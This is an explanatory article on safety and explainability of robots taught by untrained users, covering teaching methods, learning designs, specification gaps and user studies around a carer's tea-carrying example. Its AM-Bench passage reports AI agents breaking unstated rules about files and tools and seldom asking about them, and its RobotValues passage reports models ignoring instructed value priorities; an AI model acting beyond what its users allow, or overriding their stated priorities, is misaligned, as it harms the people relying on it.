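# Safety and explainability of robots that learn from untrained users

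## How do robots learn from people who are not engineers?

Robots that learn from untrained users change their behaviour after installation based on what those users show them, tell them or correct. An untrained user is anyone who teaches, directs or works beside a robot without training in robotics or programming, such as a nurse, a warehouse packer or someone with a robot arm at home. Researchers have worked on the idea for decades, at first calling it "programming by demonstration". Interest grew sharply after 2023, when large neural networks began to turn camera images and plain sentences directly into robot movements.

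Most working robots do not learn from untrained users. In a car plant, an engineer programs an arm once, tests the program and puts a fence around the machine, and the arm repeats the same movement until somebody reprograms it. Single-purpose robots like this, which paint cars or assemble circuit boards, still make up most of the robots in use, according to *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026). Much of their safety comes from the fence, which keeps people out so that the arm can move at full speed without sensors to detect them.

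In November 2026 the Swiss company Embodied AI (2026) unveiled a wheeled humanoid that needs neither a safety fence nor a one-off program. A human operator steers the robot from its first shift, the robot records every run, and the company's software trains on the recordings until the robot can do the job alone, typically within a month. The operator then stays available for situations the robot has not met before. Because the robot learns from data collected on the job, its behaviour on the factory floor changes from one month to the next.

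A carer in a home might want a robot arm to carry a hot drink across a table that has an open laptop on it and a person sitting beside it. She knows that tea scalds, that the person sometimes leans forward without warning, and that a spill would ruin the laptop. She does not know what a joint angle is, and she will never write down what she knows as a list of rules. She resembles the teacher whom Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, in *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, assume for the whole field, someone with relevant knowledge of the task but not necessarily any expertise in robotics or teaching.

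### Ways of teaching

The carer can begin with a demonstration. She can take hold of the robot's arm and lead it over the table (kinesthetic teaching). This needs no equipment beyond the robot, whose joint sensors record the motion, as *A Practical Roadmap to Learning from Demonstration for Robotic Manipulators in Manufacturing* (2024) explains. She can also steer the arm from a distance with a joystick or virtual-reality headset (teleoperation), or carry the cup herself while a camera records her.

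Showing a robot how to carry a cup by carrying it yourself is the easiest way for a person to teach the task, but the hardest for the software to learn from, because a hand and a gripper move differently. *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* describes one solution, a method called HAND from Bıyık's group. HAND tracks the path of the person's hand in a video, searches old recordings of the robot for segments with a similar path, and trains the robot on those. In real-world trials, it learned long tasks in under four minutes from a single hand demonstration.

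People's preferred teaching method depends on how much teaching they expect to do. In the user study in *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025), most participants preferred guiding the arm by hand for one specific task, but most chose remote steering when asked how they would collect data on a large scale. Remote steering also produced more varied data. A carer who will demonstrate the drink task only three times would probably guide the arm by hand, so her robot is likely to learn from a few rather similar examples.

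A carer can correct a robot by intervening while it acts, for example by grabbing its arm or pressing stop when a cup drifts over a laptop. This takes less effort than a full demonstration, but Baraka and colleagues point out that it depends on her spotting the fault and shows only part of the behaviour she wants. The timing of an intervention is also informative, since people often step in before anything has gone wrong. Bıyık describes a model called MILE that builds on this. It assumes that a person takes over when she expects her own action to be better than the robot's by enough to justify the effort of intervening. If she could have stepped in and did not, the software therefore counts the robot's behaviour as acceptable. This inference is reliable only if she is paying attention. If she has turned away to find the sugar and the software still treats her as watching, a cup passing over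 the keyboard is recorded as approved.

Ratings are simpler still. After each attempt, the carer marks it good or bad, or gives it a number. A bad mark does not show what the robot should have done instead, and people's marks vary with their mood and attention. Learning algorithms also treat ratings in different ways, and the carer does not know which one applies. Baraka and colleagues list several: a rating can be a reward to accumulate, a label to predict, or a measure of how much better the action was than what the robot currently tends to do.

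An untrained user may find it easier to choose between two movements that the robot shows her. People can often recognise the better of two behaviours without being able to describe or perform it. The method breaks down when both options are poor. Baraka and colleagues give the example of a person wearing a powered exoskeleton, who can hardly say which of two uncomfortable gaits is more comfortable. Each answer also gives the robot very little information, so the number of questions matters. In the user study in *CRED* (2026), which covered tabletop and navigation tasks, each participant answered six questions per task. In work that Bıyık summarises, choosing questions by how much information their answers would give made learning about ten times more data-efficient than other methods at the time.

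People can also correct robots in ordinary language, such as "keep it away from the computer". One of Bıyık's language methods took almost half the time of pairwise choices, because the user watches one movement instead of two and decides which aspect to mention. The closest published match to the carer's problem is *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026). Its participants, who included five novices, watched a robot arm's current movement next to a target movement and typed corrections to make the first match the second. One target preference was to avoid electronics when carrying coffee. Because the researchers chose the preferences and showed participants the right answer, the study tests whether typed words can convey a rule that the teacher has just seen illustrated. It does not test whether a carer would think to mention the laptop.

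When people can choose how to help a robot learn, they suggest more than these methods. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots learning and asked how they would help. One robot was an assistive arm pushing a box of medication across a table towards a patient. The 204 answers included feedback, corrective advice and demonstration, but also plain information ("provide a map with dirty area and furniture") and deliberately leaving the robot alone. None of these people taught a real robot, so the study shows what they were inclined to do but not how well it would have worked.

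### What changes inside the robot

Every robot has a policy, the rule or trained network that turns what the robot senses into what it does. Kadam and Parsa (2026) write it as π(Aₜ | oₜ) in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, where oₜ is the robot's input at time t (camera images, an instruction, its joint positions) and Aₜ is a short sequence of future actions. Teaching changes the policy, but which part changes depends on the robot's design.

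In the simplest design, a carer changes a stored movement by guiding the robot's arm by hand. The arm saves the joint positions and replays them. This is predictable, and anyone can check the movement by watching it once. However, the recording contains the path but not the reason for it. If the carer teaches the arm to carry tea around a laptop and somebody then moves the laptop a foot to the left, the arm carries the tea straight over it.

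A second design stores a reward function, a score for behaviour that the robot tries to maximise. For the drink, the score might fall with every second the cup spends above the laptop and every extra centimetre of travel, and teaching sets how much each counts. A person can teach the robot by choosing between two movements. The Bradley-Terry model, a common model of human choice, gives the probability that the person picks movement A over movement B as exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)), where R is the score. The person is more likely to pick the movement with the higher score, but the model allows for mistakes.

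In an example with invented numbers, the software begins with two equally likely guesses about the carer. If she cares about the laptop, a detour round it scores 2 and the short cut scores 0. If she cares only about speed, the detour scores 0 and the short cut scores 1. She would pick the detour 88% of the time under the laptop guess and 27% under the speed guess. When she picks the detour, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the laptop guess from 50% to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or about 77%, and a second identical choice raises it to 91%. A planner then searches for the movement with the highest expected score. Because the score depends on the laptop's position and not on a fixed path, the route changes when the laptop moves.

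The robot's list of guesses may not include the carer's real reason. If the carer chose the detour to keep the tea away from the seated person, for example, the calculation would be the same, and the robot would still end up 91% sure of the wrong reason.

In the newest robots, teaching changes the weights of a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes camera images and a sentence and outputs robot movements. Weights are the network's adjustable numbers, and most recent models have between three and seven billion of them, by Kadam and Parsa's count. Developers start with a network that has already learned from images and text on the web, then fine-tune it by feeding it recorded situations and adjusting the weights until its output matches the robot actions recorded in them. Later models followed the approach of Google's RT-2, introduced in July 2023. Understanding AI's *How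 Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* describes how RT-2's robot, told to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift, moved it towards her photograph, though she appeared nowhere in the robot's own training data. Knowledge from the web helps the carer, whose robot may already recognise laptops and mugs, but no one can look inside the network and find a readable rule about laptops. Bıyık says fine-tuning normally takes hundreds of good demonstrations per task, usually teleoperated, which is far more than a carer will provide.

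Some systems avoid retraining. The American company Skild AI gives its S1 model one video of a person doing a task, and the robot attempts the task with the model's weights unchanged, much as a chatbot follows an example in a prompt. According to TecnoAndroid's *Skild AI, il robot impara un compito guardando un solo video*, the robot succeeded 66% of the time on new tasks. Conventional training needed about 380 demonstrations to match that rate, and reached 86% with 2,000.

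### One household or a whole fleet

So far the carer's lesson has stayed in the carer's robot, but many companies pool data from robots in many places. The robots send their data to a central server, engineers retrain one shared policy, and every robot receives the new version. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a large example with 96 robots. Experts first taught the policy through demonstrations and corrections. After that, the people beside the robots only reset the scene and marked each attempt as a success or a failure. The system imitated the successful attempts and used the failures to decide which successes to practise more. On a phone-packaging task, the success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3% over 120 trials on two robots that had contributed no training data.

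In a household, this changes who teaches the robot. The arm may start carrying the tea differently because of something that happened in another building, without the carer's involvement. The success mark also conveys little about how the robot did the task. A cup that reaches its destination counts as a success however close it passed to somebody's face, unless the person marking it decides otherwise.

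Real products mix the two arrangements. The American firm 1X sells a home humanoid called NEO, and SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* describes how its owner can book a session in which a company employee in a virtual-reality headset steers the robot through an unfamiliar chore. The session teaches that robot and also improves the model that every NEO runs on. Owners can also steer NEO themselves. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announces a service that lets businesses upload their own recordings and fine-tune the company's models on servers it manages. Google DeepMind (2026) has given early partners a model that runs on the robot itself and adapts to a new robot body with a few hours of data, so companies use central servers at least as much for commercial reasons as for technical ones.

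### Safety, assurance and explanation

Safety here mainly means avoiding physical harm to people, animals and property, such as scalding someone, running over a cat or ruining a laptop. It differs from success at the task. A robot arm bringing someone tea can fail safely by stopping halfway and holding the tea still, or complete the delivery dangerously by carrying the tea across the person's lap. Success rates still give a sense of scale. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time will make 100 mistakes a day.

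Assurance means producing evidence and arguments that a system is acceptably safe, in a form that others can examine. For a factory robot arm, an assessor can inspect the program and the fence. A robot arm taught by a carer is harder to assess because each lesson may change it.

An explanation is whatever lets a person know what the robot has learned, what it will do or why. *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* (2023) describes this as explaining the robot's decision-making to the human and exposing its internal state. An explanation can be a single sentence. In the user study in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), participants gave demonstrations under three conditions: after a plain-language message naming the feature the robot was unsure about, after watching the robot's current best attempt, and with no context. For the carer, the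 plain-language message might be that the arm is unsure how far to stay from the laptop.

### How far the robots have come

In early 2025 Baraka and colleagues wrote that no robot yet let its users teach it as they would a pet, a child or a junior colleague. Robots have become much more capable since then, though not always by learning from the people around them. In September 2026 the Californian company Figure published results for its Helix 2.5 model, whose robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes they had never entered. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that they completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version that was not pretrained on the company's recordings of human behaviour. Figure did not change the model between homes, according to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger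 homes*, so the robots learned nothing from the households they visited.

The Business Times' *‘My ultimate dream is a bit like The Matrix’* reports that robots competed to serve drinks without spilling at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August. NEO can do only basic chores at first, and cooking is blocked. Rachman and colleagues call the more versatile robots "glitchy" and quote Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, who expects robots in daily life within five to ten years. Three years ago, he said, his answer would have been "Probably not in my lifetime."

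## What changes for safety when nobody writes the specification down?

Safety engineers normally start from a complete description of the task, including what the robot arm will pick up, where it will put it and where people will stand. They check that description for hazards, meaning ways somebody could get hurt, and reduce any risk that is too high, for example by slowing the arm down or keeping it further from people. The robot starts work only after that.

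Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014) argued in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* that teaching a robot new tasks "on the fly" is at odds with assessing its safety in advance. They were writing about factory arms that share a workspace with people and so cannot be fenced off. ISO's guidance for such arms, TS 15066, was then in draft. It required experts to assess the finished hardware, software, workplace and task before anyone used the robot, and assumed that they could predict every dangerous situation. If a worker teaches the arm a new task after the experts have left, their assessment no longer covers what the arm does, and that worker is also the person it may hit.

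In a home, people who did not teach the robot are also at risk. The person sitting beside the carer's table did not choose the cup's route and may not know that anyone taught the arm to follow it.

Even careful teaching does not guarantee safe movement, because the robot's body differs from its teacher's. Eder and colleagues cite a 1997 experiment in which a robot learned to swing up a pendulum by watching a person do it. The robot's hand moved quite differently from the person's, so an assessor who had approved the person's movement would still have had to assess the robot's. The carer faces the same problem if she teaches by carrying the cup herself. Her wrist keeps the tea level without her thinking about it, but a robot arm that copies only the path of her hand may not keep it level.

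Eder and colleagues still saw an advantage in human teachers, who can steer a robot's learning towards safe results. They proposed building safety requirements into the learning algorithms and moving part of the safety checking to when the robot is at work.

### Formal and informal specifications

A formal specification states a task and its safety rules precisely enough for a machine or an assessor to check. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiGuard*, wrote such rules for 200 simulated household tasks, using a temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens when. In this notation, G p means that p is true at every moment, and p W q means that p stays true until q happens, or for good if q never happens. A specification for the carer's drink might read:

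G ¬spilled ∧ (¬moved W lidded)

The rules are that the drink never spills and that nobody moves the cup until it has a lid. A program turns each rule into a small checker that follows the simulation step by step and records any violation when it occurs, so no person or other AI model has to judge whether the run looked safe.

An informal specification conveys the task through examples, corrections or ordinary language and leaves many rules unstated. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (2026) states that formal specifications are often unavailable or too difficult for non-experts to provide, and proposes inferring them from demonstrations.

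People also leave a great deal out when they give instructions in plain words. In *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, Xu and Wu (2026) showed 50 people videos of 15 tasks and asked them to write the instruction they would give another person. As the tasks grew longer, the share of necessary details (the action, the object and the destination) that people mentioned in any form fell from 95% to 74%, and the share they named outright fell from 89% to 27%. The study measured task details, not safety rules, but people are probably no more thorough about dangers they take for granted. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking a robot to "clean the kitchen". Anyone who asks this expects the robot not to mix bleach with ammonia, but hardly anyone would say so.

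A missing rule is hard to notice afterwards, because the robot can finish the task without it. When Peng and colleagues tested robot policies trained on their demonstrations, each policy broke a safety rule in between 6% and 21% of its successful runs.

### From the carer's wish to the spilled tea

*Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) is a position paper on what a household robot needs to stay safe. It reports no new experiments and its household scenes are thought experiments, but it draws on other researchers' tests of physical robots. Its main example, a robot carrying a hot drink past a person or a dog, is close to the carer's. The paper lists six links between what someone wants and what happens, and an informal specification can break any of them.

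The *task objective* is to deliver the drink. Demonstrations convey this fairly well, but if the carer always sets the cup down in the same place, the arm may learn to bring the drink to that spot instead of to the person.

The *intended safety requirement* is that the drink must not spill on anyone. This requirement exists only in the carer's mind, so nobody can compare the arm's behaviour with it.

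The *implemented representation* is the form the requirement takes inside the robot, such as a rule, a cost function or a learned habit. An engineer who writes a rule can at least read it back, but the carer sees only the arm's movements and has to guess the rule behind them. The representation can also be too narrow, for example by covering people but not the dog.

The *supporting evidence* is what the robot has observed about the load, the route and the people nearby. The carer glances at the cup and sees that it is full, but nothing in her demonstration marks that glance as part of the task, so the arm may never check the cup. Evidence also goes out of date, for example when the seated person leans forward just after the robot has confirmed the way is clear.

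The *selected action* is the movement the robot chooses or its checks allow. If somebody says "hurry up" to a robot carrying tea, it should limit its speed or refuse, but nobody has told it what speed is too fast.

The *physical outcome* is what happens when the arm moves. The cup may be heavier than the one in the demonstration, or the table may wobble. Without a written requirement to compare the outcome with, a near miss counts as a success.

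According to Tsai and colleagues, passing a safety check therefore shows only that an action satisfied one representation, using certain evidence, at one moment. They also assume that the rest of the robot's software cannot bypass the safety mechanism, and that the robot has enough information, time and control to do something safe.

### How protection fails

Tsai and colleagues ask whether, as a situation changes, the rule a robot is following is still the right one and whether the robot can still obey it. They describe three ways the robot can fail.

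A robot can misread the context. In the central example from Tsai and colleagues, someone asks a robot to move a desk lamp whose cord is caught around the handle of a glass pitcher near the table's edge. The arm keeps well clear of the pitcher, which satisfies a rule about the distance between them, but when it lifts the lamp, the cord drags the pitcher off the table. They propose that the robot look from another angle or ask whenever it cannot see where the cord runs. They would test this with pairs of trials in which the request and the objects stay the same and only the cord changes.

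Some evidence from a physical robot suggests that understanding the scene is the weak point. A system called CORE works out safety rules from camera images. In 30 trials on a four-legged robot, its failures came from misunderstanding the situation or drawing a boundary in the wrong place, and none came from failing to enforce a correct boundary. This is a small sample from one system.

A robot can also lose track of what has already happened. Tsai and colleagues imagine one that wipes up paint with a dark cloth and is interrupted while rinsing it. Later it has to wipe a pale chair. The folded cloth looks clean but may still have paint on it, even if the word "cleaned" appears in the robot's record. In a simpler case, the carer asks for the television remote while the arm is still holding the tea, and the arm has to put the tea down safely before it does anything else. She is unlikely to mention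 this, because a person would do it without being told.

Finally, a robot can notice the danger when no safe response remains. Hynninen and Kyrki (2026), in *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots*, tested emergency stops on a real robot arm carrying an open cylinder of water 80 mm wide and filled to 60 mm. When the arm braked without accounting for the liquid, it stopped in 0.72 seconds and the water's surface tilted by 26.4 degrees. When the software modelled the water as a swinging pendulum and limited the tilt to 5 degrees, the arm took 0.99 seconds to stop and the tilt reached 5.0 degrees. In this container, a flat surface tilted by 26.4 degrees rises about 20 mm up the side, compared with 3.5 mm at 5 degrees.

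The spill-free stop took 0.27 seconds longer, so the arm would have had to start braking sooner. The extra time depends on the movement, though. At another point on the same path, the two stops took almost the same time (0.68 seconds with the liquid model and 0.70 without), and the model still reduced the tilt from 8.9 to 5.7 degrees.

A sensible carer would practise with an empty cup, which the arm can stop abruptly without spilling anything. Tsai and colleagues describe the same problem with a robot that delivers an empty container and then a full one. The sudden stop that worked the first time throws the liquid at the person who stepped into the robot's path.

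### Three faults with different remedies

A robot can cause a spill because nobody conveyed the relevant rule, because somebody conveyed it ambiguously, or because two people want different things. These causes need different remedies, even though the resulting spills look the same.

The best measurement of the difference between a missing rule and an ambiguous one comes from software, not robots. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 48 computer tasks to AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps. Each task had rules about what the agent was allowed to do, such as which files it could open. The study stated the rules in full, made them ambiguous or left them out, and ran each version 2,880 times.

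| How the rules reached the agent | Obeyed the rules | Completed the task | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in full | 98.7% | 77.0% | 76.5% |
| Stated ambiguously | 46.6% | 72.3% | 33.7% |
| Left out | 4.7% | 77.5% | 0.0% |

Task completion hardly changed, so someone who looked only at the finished work would not have known that a rule was missing. The 4.7% compliance with missing rules should not be read as a forecast for kitchens, because the researchers deliberately supplied tools that broke the rules, and an ordinary room may contain fewer of them. The agents also seldom asked about rules. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers to the questions the agents did ask would have raised compliance only to 9.4%.

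According to *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a number of studies wrongly treat missing information as ambiguity. An instruction is ambiguous when it has several possible readings. "Pick up the cup" is ambiguous with several cups in view but not with one, as *AmbiK* (2025), a dataset of kitchen instructions, illustrates. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (2026) defines an instruction as ambiguous if missing or vague information forces a robot into "hazardous guesswork" or a request for clarification. This definition usefully excludes harmless vagueness, but it also counts missing information as ambiguity. The difference matters because a robot that sees two cups has a reason to ask which one, while a robot whose carer has never mentioned the laptop has no such prompt. It has to learn from some other source that tea can damage electronics.

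When users want different things, more information does not help. A carer may clearly tell the robot to stop the cup at arm's length, while the person in the chair just as clearly asks for it within easy reach. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) defines conflict strictly. Each person can prefer an option, reject it or have no view, and any combination is a conflict unless everyone agrees, or some people prefer one option and the rest neither oppose it nor prefer another. A robot programmed to assume it has one teacher will treat the two people's corrections as one person's random mistakes.

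When people give a robot conflicting rules, someone has to decide whose rule applies. Tsai and colleagues propose that robots take in safety requirements separately from tasks, with a record of who set each requirement and who may change it. If a homeowner has closed off a room, a guest can still ask the robot to fetch something from it, but the request does not reopen the room.

Current models may not follow such a decision even when they receive it. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested ten vision-language models, a kind of AI that some robots use for planning, on about 8,700 household scenes in which human values conflict. In one, a robot could mop a slippery hallway or comfort a woman crying there. By default, the models tended to put safety above privacy. When told to prioritise a value that went against their usual preference, they chose the wrong action about 80% of the time.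 The scenes were computer-generated and the models picked from a list of actions, so the result concerns planning and not movement. Still, a robot that plans with such a model might stay with a resident who has asked to be left alone while she dresses.

### Would writing it down make the robot safer?

There is a good case against written specifications, because they leave out hazards too. Sinha and colleagues consider it infeasible to list every common-sense rule a household robot would need, such as not handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old or leaving a blanket on a space heater. Even in *ManiGuard*, which has formal rules and automatic checks, "safe" means only that a run broke none of the rules the researchers thought to encode.

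Writing a rule down does not guarantee that a robot will follow it. Peng and colleagues trained each of three robot policies with no safety rule, with the rule in plain words and with the rule in logic. They measured how often each robot avoided a violation once it had touched the objects. On a task that required closing a jar before lifting it, stating the rule helped all three policies, and plain words helped most. The strongest policy went from 61.0% without the rule to 73.5% with words and 69.2% with logic. On a longer stacking task, the same policy fell from 69.7% to 61.5% with words and 62.7% with logic, and results for the other two were mixed.

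A resident knows things that no engineer could. In a test of the planning system *OntoPlan* (2026), a user asked a robot to return the coffee cups in the living room to where they had come from. The robot asked where that was. It reached the goal when the user answered that they came from the kitchen on another floor, but not when it received a fixed automatic reply instead. The carer has the same kind of knowledge, and it matters more, when they know that the seated person leans forward without warning.

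So an engineer's list would not be enough, and the carer's teaching isn't enough either. She knows who leans forward, but she has no reason to know that a full cup can need an extra quarter of a second to stop. An engineer can measure the stopping time without visiting the house. Sinha and colleagues draw a similar line between physical safety and rules that depend on what objects mean to people. Engineers can define the physical states that a robot must avoid and have decades of methods for avoiding them, but those methods often fall short for the second kind of rule. It makes sense for engineers to write down limits on speed, force and tilt, and for the people in the house to supply the rest.

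Even an incomplete written list has the advantage that someone else can read it. A colleague who reads the rules for the drink may notice that they mention people but not dogs, whereas nobody reviewing three demonstrations can see the dog that was asleep in another room. Some hazards will escape both the engineer and the resident. The cord around the pitcher's handle may be there for only one afternoon, so it would never be on an engineer's list, and the person who asks for the lamp may not have looked.

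## How well do untrained people teach robots?

When residents teach a robot rules that engineers cannot foresee, its safety depends partly on how well they teach. Most people can teach a robot arm to repeat a short movement. They do much worse when the task has several steps or the room changes after the lesson, and they often misjudge what the robot has learned.

Experience matters even for steering a robot through a task. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) compared beginners and experts who operated a robot remotely. With the same display, six beginners succeeded in 320 of 600 trials (53%) and four experts in 360 of 400 (90%). Six other beginners used a display that showed the hand as conspicuous key points and succeeded in 441 of 600 trials (74%), which closed about half the gap. The groups were too small for statistical tests, and one of the experts was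 the paper's first author.

Guiding an arm by hand is easier for a beginner. In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to teach an arm three tasks on an electronics test board, then had the arm replay each recording. For hand-guided recordings, 88% of replays succeeded at picking up a peg, 83% at touching a point with a probe and 58% at wrapping a cable round a fixture. The participants usually understood the goal, but their recordings failed because a grip slipped, a probe missed its point or the last step was missing. The board was unchanged for the replays, so these figures show how well people record a movement, not whether the robot could cope with a change.

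### Teaching a task with several steps

In *Teaching the Teacher*, Moorman, Luebbers and colleagues (2026) tested longer tasks in a room that does change. They asked 48 people to teach a robot arm to set a table and to mix potting soil from buckets of sand, lime and manure. Participants had up to 40 minutes for each task. They listed the skills the robot would need, such as "go to the bucket" and "scoop", guided the arm through each skill once, and then combined the skills into a plan for each task.

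The robot stored the shape of each movement and adapted it to new start and end points. If a participant tied a skill to an object, the end point moved with the object. For example, a participant who stopped the arm five inches above the sand bucket and tied the skill to that bucket taught the arm to stop five inches above the bucket wherever the bucket stood. If the participant did not tie the skill to anything, the arm returned to the same spot in the air.

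All participants could have the arm replay what they had taught. Twelve had only this replay. Another twelve also wore an augmented-reality headset, which showed an animated copy of the robot performing the learned skill in the real room, on up to four objects at once. A third group of twelve had the replay and written advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o model on their list of skills and their demonstrations. The last twelve had the replay, the headset and the written advice.

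The researchers then ran the recipes on the real arm and counted the checkpoints it passed, such as closing the gripper on the fork and opening it over the right place. They tested the tasks that participants had taught, new tasks that needed the same skills, and the original tasks with the objects moved.

| Help during teaching | All tasks | Tasks they had taught | New tasks | Objects moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
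| Replay only | 0.193 | 0.333 | 0.184 | 0.063 |
| Replay and written advice | 0.313 | 0.462 | 0.319 | 0.156 |
| Replay and headset previews | 0.319 | 0.428 | 0.278 | 0.251 |
| All of these | 0.556 | 0.661 | 0.571 | 0.435 |

Each score is the average share of checkpoints the robot reached, so 0.556 means that it got through a little over half of the steps, not that it finished half of the tasks. When people had only the replay, the usual way to check a taught robot, the robot got through a third of the steps in tasks they had just taught, and 6% once the objects had moved.

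The full set of help beat each of the other three conditions overall. Neither the advice nor the previews alone beat the replay by a statistically reliable margin, although a real benefit could go undetected in a group of 12. The two kinds of help deal with different mistakes. The planning advice caught a bad list of skills before anyone touched the arm, and the previews showed whether a skill learned on one bucket would work on another.

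The researchers had asked whether people with all the help would get better results in less time. They did get better results, but they spent longer teaching than people with only the replay or with the replay and previews, so some of the gain may come from the extra effort.

GPT-4o's comments on individual demonstrations did not help. The model received a plot of the arm's path and pictures of the start and end of each demonstration, and it sometimes misidentified objects or described ones that were not there. People who used these comments more did not get better results, so Moorman and colleagues dropped the comments from their final design. But the best-scoring group had also received the comments, so no group tested exactly the system that the researchers recommend.

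People's scores were also unrelated to how often they replayed their skills on the real arm. People who used the previews more tended to score slightly higher, but those with less experience of robots used them less. This is a concern for the carer, who would need the previews most.

### Predicting what the robot will do

A carer who wrongly expects the arm to succeed may leave the room instead of staying beside it. Moorman and colleagues asked participants to rate, for each task, how strongly they agreed with statements such as "The robot will succeed at accomplishing the task". They converted the answers to a number between 0 and 1 and measured how far it was from the robot's actual score. People with all the help made closer predictions than people with only the replay on the new tasks and the moved objects, but the researchers found no reliable effect on the tasks that people had taught.

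This result does not show that people became better judges. If everyone had predicted 0.7, whatever help they had, the average distance would have been about 0.5 with only the replay and 0.15 with all the help, simply because the second robot performed better. The measure also leaves out the direction of the error, so a carer who is too cautious can score the same as one who is too confident.

*Train your robot in AR* (2025) offers more direct evidence of overconfidence. Staff at a research institute put on a headset in a lobby, mostly without supervision, and taught a virtual robot to use kitchen appliances. They could then look at a food and give an order such as "make it hot". For 19 of the 84 requests, the person had neither demonstrated the skill nor answered a question about it. These users presumably assumed the robot would work it out from similar examples. The robot had a plan for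 only six of the 19.

Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, tried to measure the gap between what a teacher means and what a robot learns. They recruited 150 people online to teach a virtual robot the rules of a puzzle by placing three tokens at a time. Three tokens of different colours, for example, taught it that colours must differ. Participants also wrote down, in ten words or fewer, what they were trying to teach. The robot never received these words, but a language model matched them with the list of things the robot could learn. The score for each round was:

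mismatch = 1 − (learned concepts that the teacher intended) / (all concepts learned)

A score of 0 means the teacher intended everything the robot learned, and 1 means the teacher intended none of it. Rounds in which the robot learned nothing also count as 1. One group of 50 received feedback based on the score and taught the robot 80.9% of the concepts. Another group heard only whether the robot had learned something and taught it 73.4%, and the third received no feedback and taught it 68.3%. The first group's advantage over the second was barely significant on a one-sided test, while its advantage over the third was clearer.

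The better teachers did not feel they understood the robot. Participants rated whether they had a correct mental model of how it learned (their picture of what it knows and will do), and all three groups averaged between 2.1 and 2.3 out of 5, with the mismatch feedback group lowest.

The score also ignores what the robot failed to learn, because it divides by what the robot did learn, and this matters for safety. In an example from Richter and colleagues, someone means to teach different shapes and different colours, but the robot learns only the colours from their tokens. They score this case 0.5, but their formula gives 1 − 1/1 = 0, a perfect match. If the carer meant to teach the arm to avoid both the laptop and the seated person, but it learned only about the laptop, the formula would show no mismatch.

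### Common mistakes

Beginners tend to cover too few situations. In *Train your robot in AR*, people who demonstrated more of the appliances trained their robots better than people who kept returning to the same one. Toasting bread was by far the most popular lesson, probably because the tutorial video used it as the example. The robots averaged 0.25 on a scale where 1 meant they had learned every correct use of every appliance, and the best reached 0.5. A carer who always teaches with the laptop on the left makes the same mistake and will not notice until someone moves the laptop.

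People also divide tasks badly. One participant in the potting-soil task planned only two skills, "Scoop Material" and "Pour Material". Each included both moving to a bucket and acting there, so the arm could not reuse one part without the other. GPT-4o advised splitting them. The participant said they did not trust this advice because it came without a reason, but that the preview gave them one. Skills can also be too vague to use, such as "move up". In *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks (ST)^2* (2025), one participant skipped three of the key points that mark where one step of a task ends and the next begins. When the participant asked the robot to run only the first part, the robot strayed too far from the expected path and had to start again.

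The carer would find "bring the tea" hard to correct if she taught it as a single movement. If she teaches lifting, carrying and setting down separately, she can redo only the part that passes the laptop.

The third common mistake is to watch one thing and lose sight of another. Someone who guides an arm by its gripper watches the gripper, and can miss where the elbow is going or how close a joint is to its limit. Bilal, Ratnayake and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of AR-Based Real-Time Feedback System for Kinesthetic Robot Teaching*, tested a headset that coloured parts of the arm when a joint neared its limit or two parts came close to colliding. Thirty-six beginners taught the arm to insert a block. Twelve saw these warnings as they taught, twelve watched a replay of their movements between attempts, and twelve had both.

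All 36 then taught a second task without help, pouring from a bottle into a cup, which requires managing the bottle's angle, its path and the arm's joints together. Those who had earlier received only the replay completed 49% of their pouring demonstrations, compared with 83% for those who had received live warnings and 82% for those who had received both. People had evidently learned something from the warnings that lasted at least until the end of the one-hour session. A carer without that training might keep the cup well clear of the laptop while the arm's elbow swings past the seated person's face.

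### Correcting a robot while it works

Once the arm is carrying tea every day, the carer will probably correct it more often than she demonstrates. Learning software often treats the absence of a correction as approval, as the MILE model does. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how far this assumption is justified in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*. Each of the 60 participants supervised an arm in 64 attempts to place coloured shapes into matching holes, and pushed it towards the right hole when they thought it was going wrong. The researchers told them the arm was learning from them, but it followed preset paths. Without correction, these would have succeeded 25% of the time for half of the participants and 75% for the rest.

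People failed to correct 11.3% of the weak robot's mistakes but only 2.8% of the competent robot's. They also corrected the competent robot in 9.8% of the runs that would have succeeded without help, compared with 2.0% for the weak one. The researchers had expected the opposite because they thought people would trust a competent robot and let its mistakes pass. They suggest that people judge a competent robot more strictly than a weak one.

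People also stepped in later with the weak robot. When the arm took short, efficient paths, they waited until about 5% of the weak robot's path remained, compared with 14% for the competent one. A late correction does no harm when the arm is holding a coloured block, but a cup of tea may already be above the keyboard by the time the person steps in.

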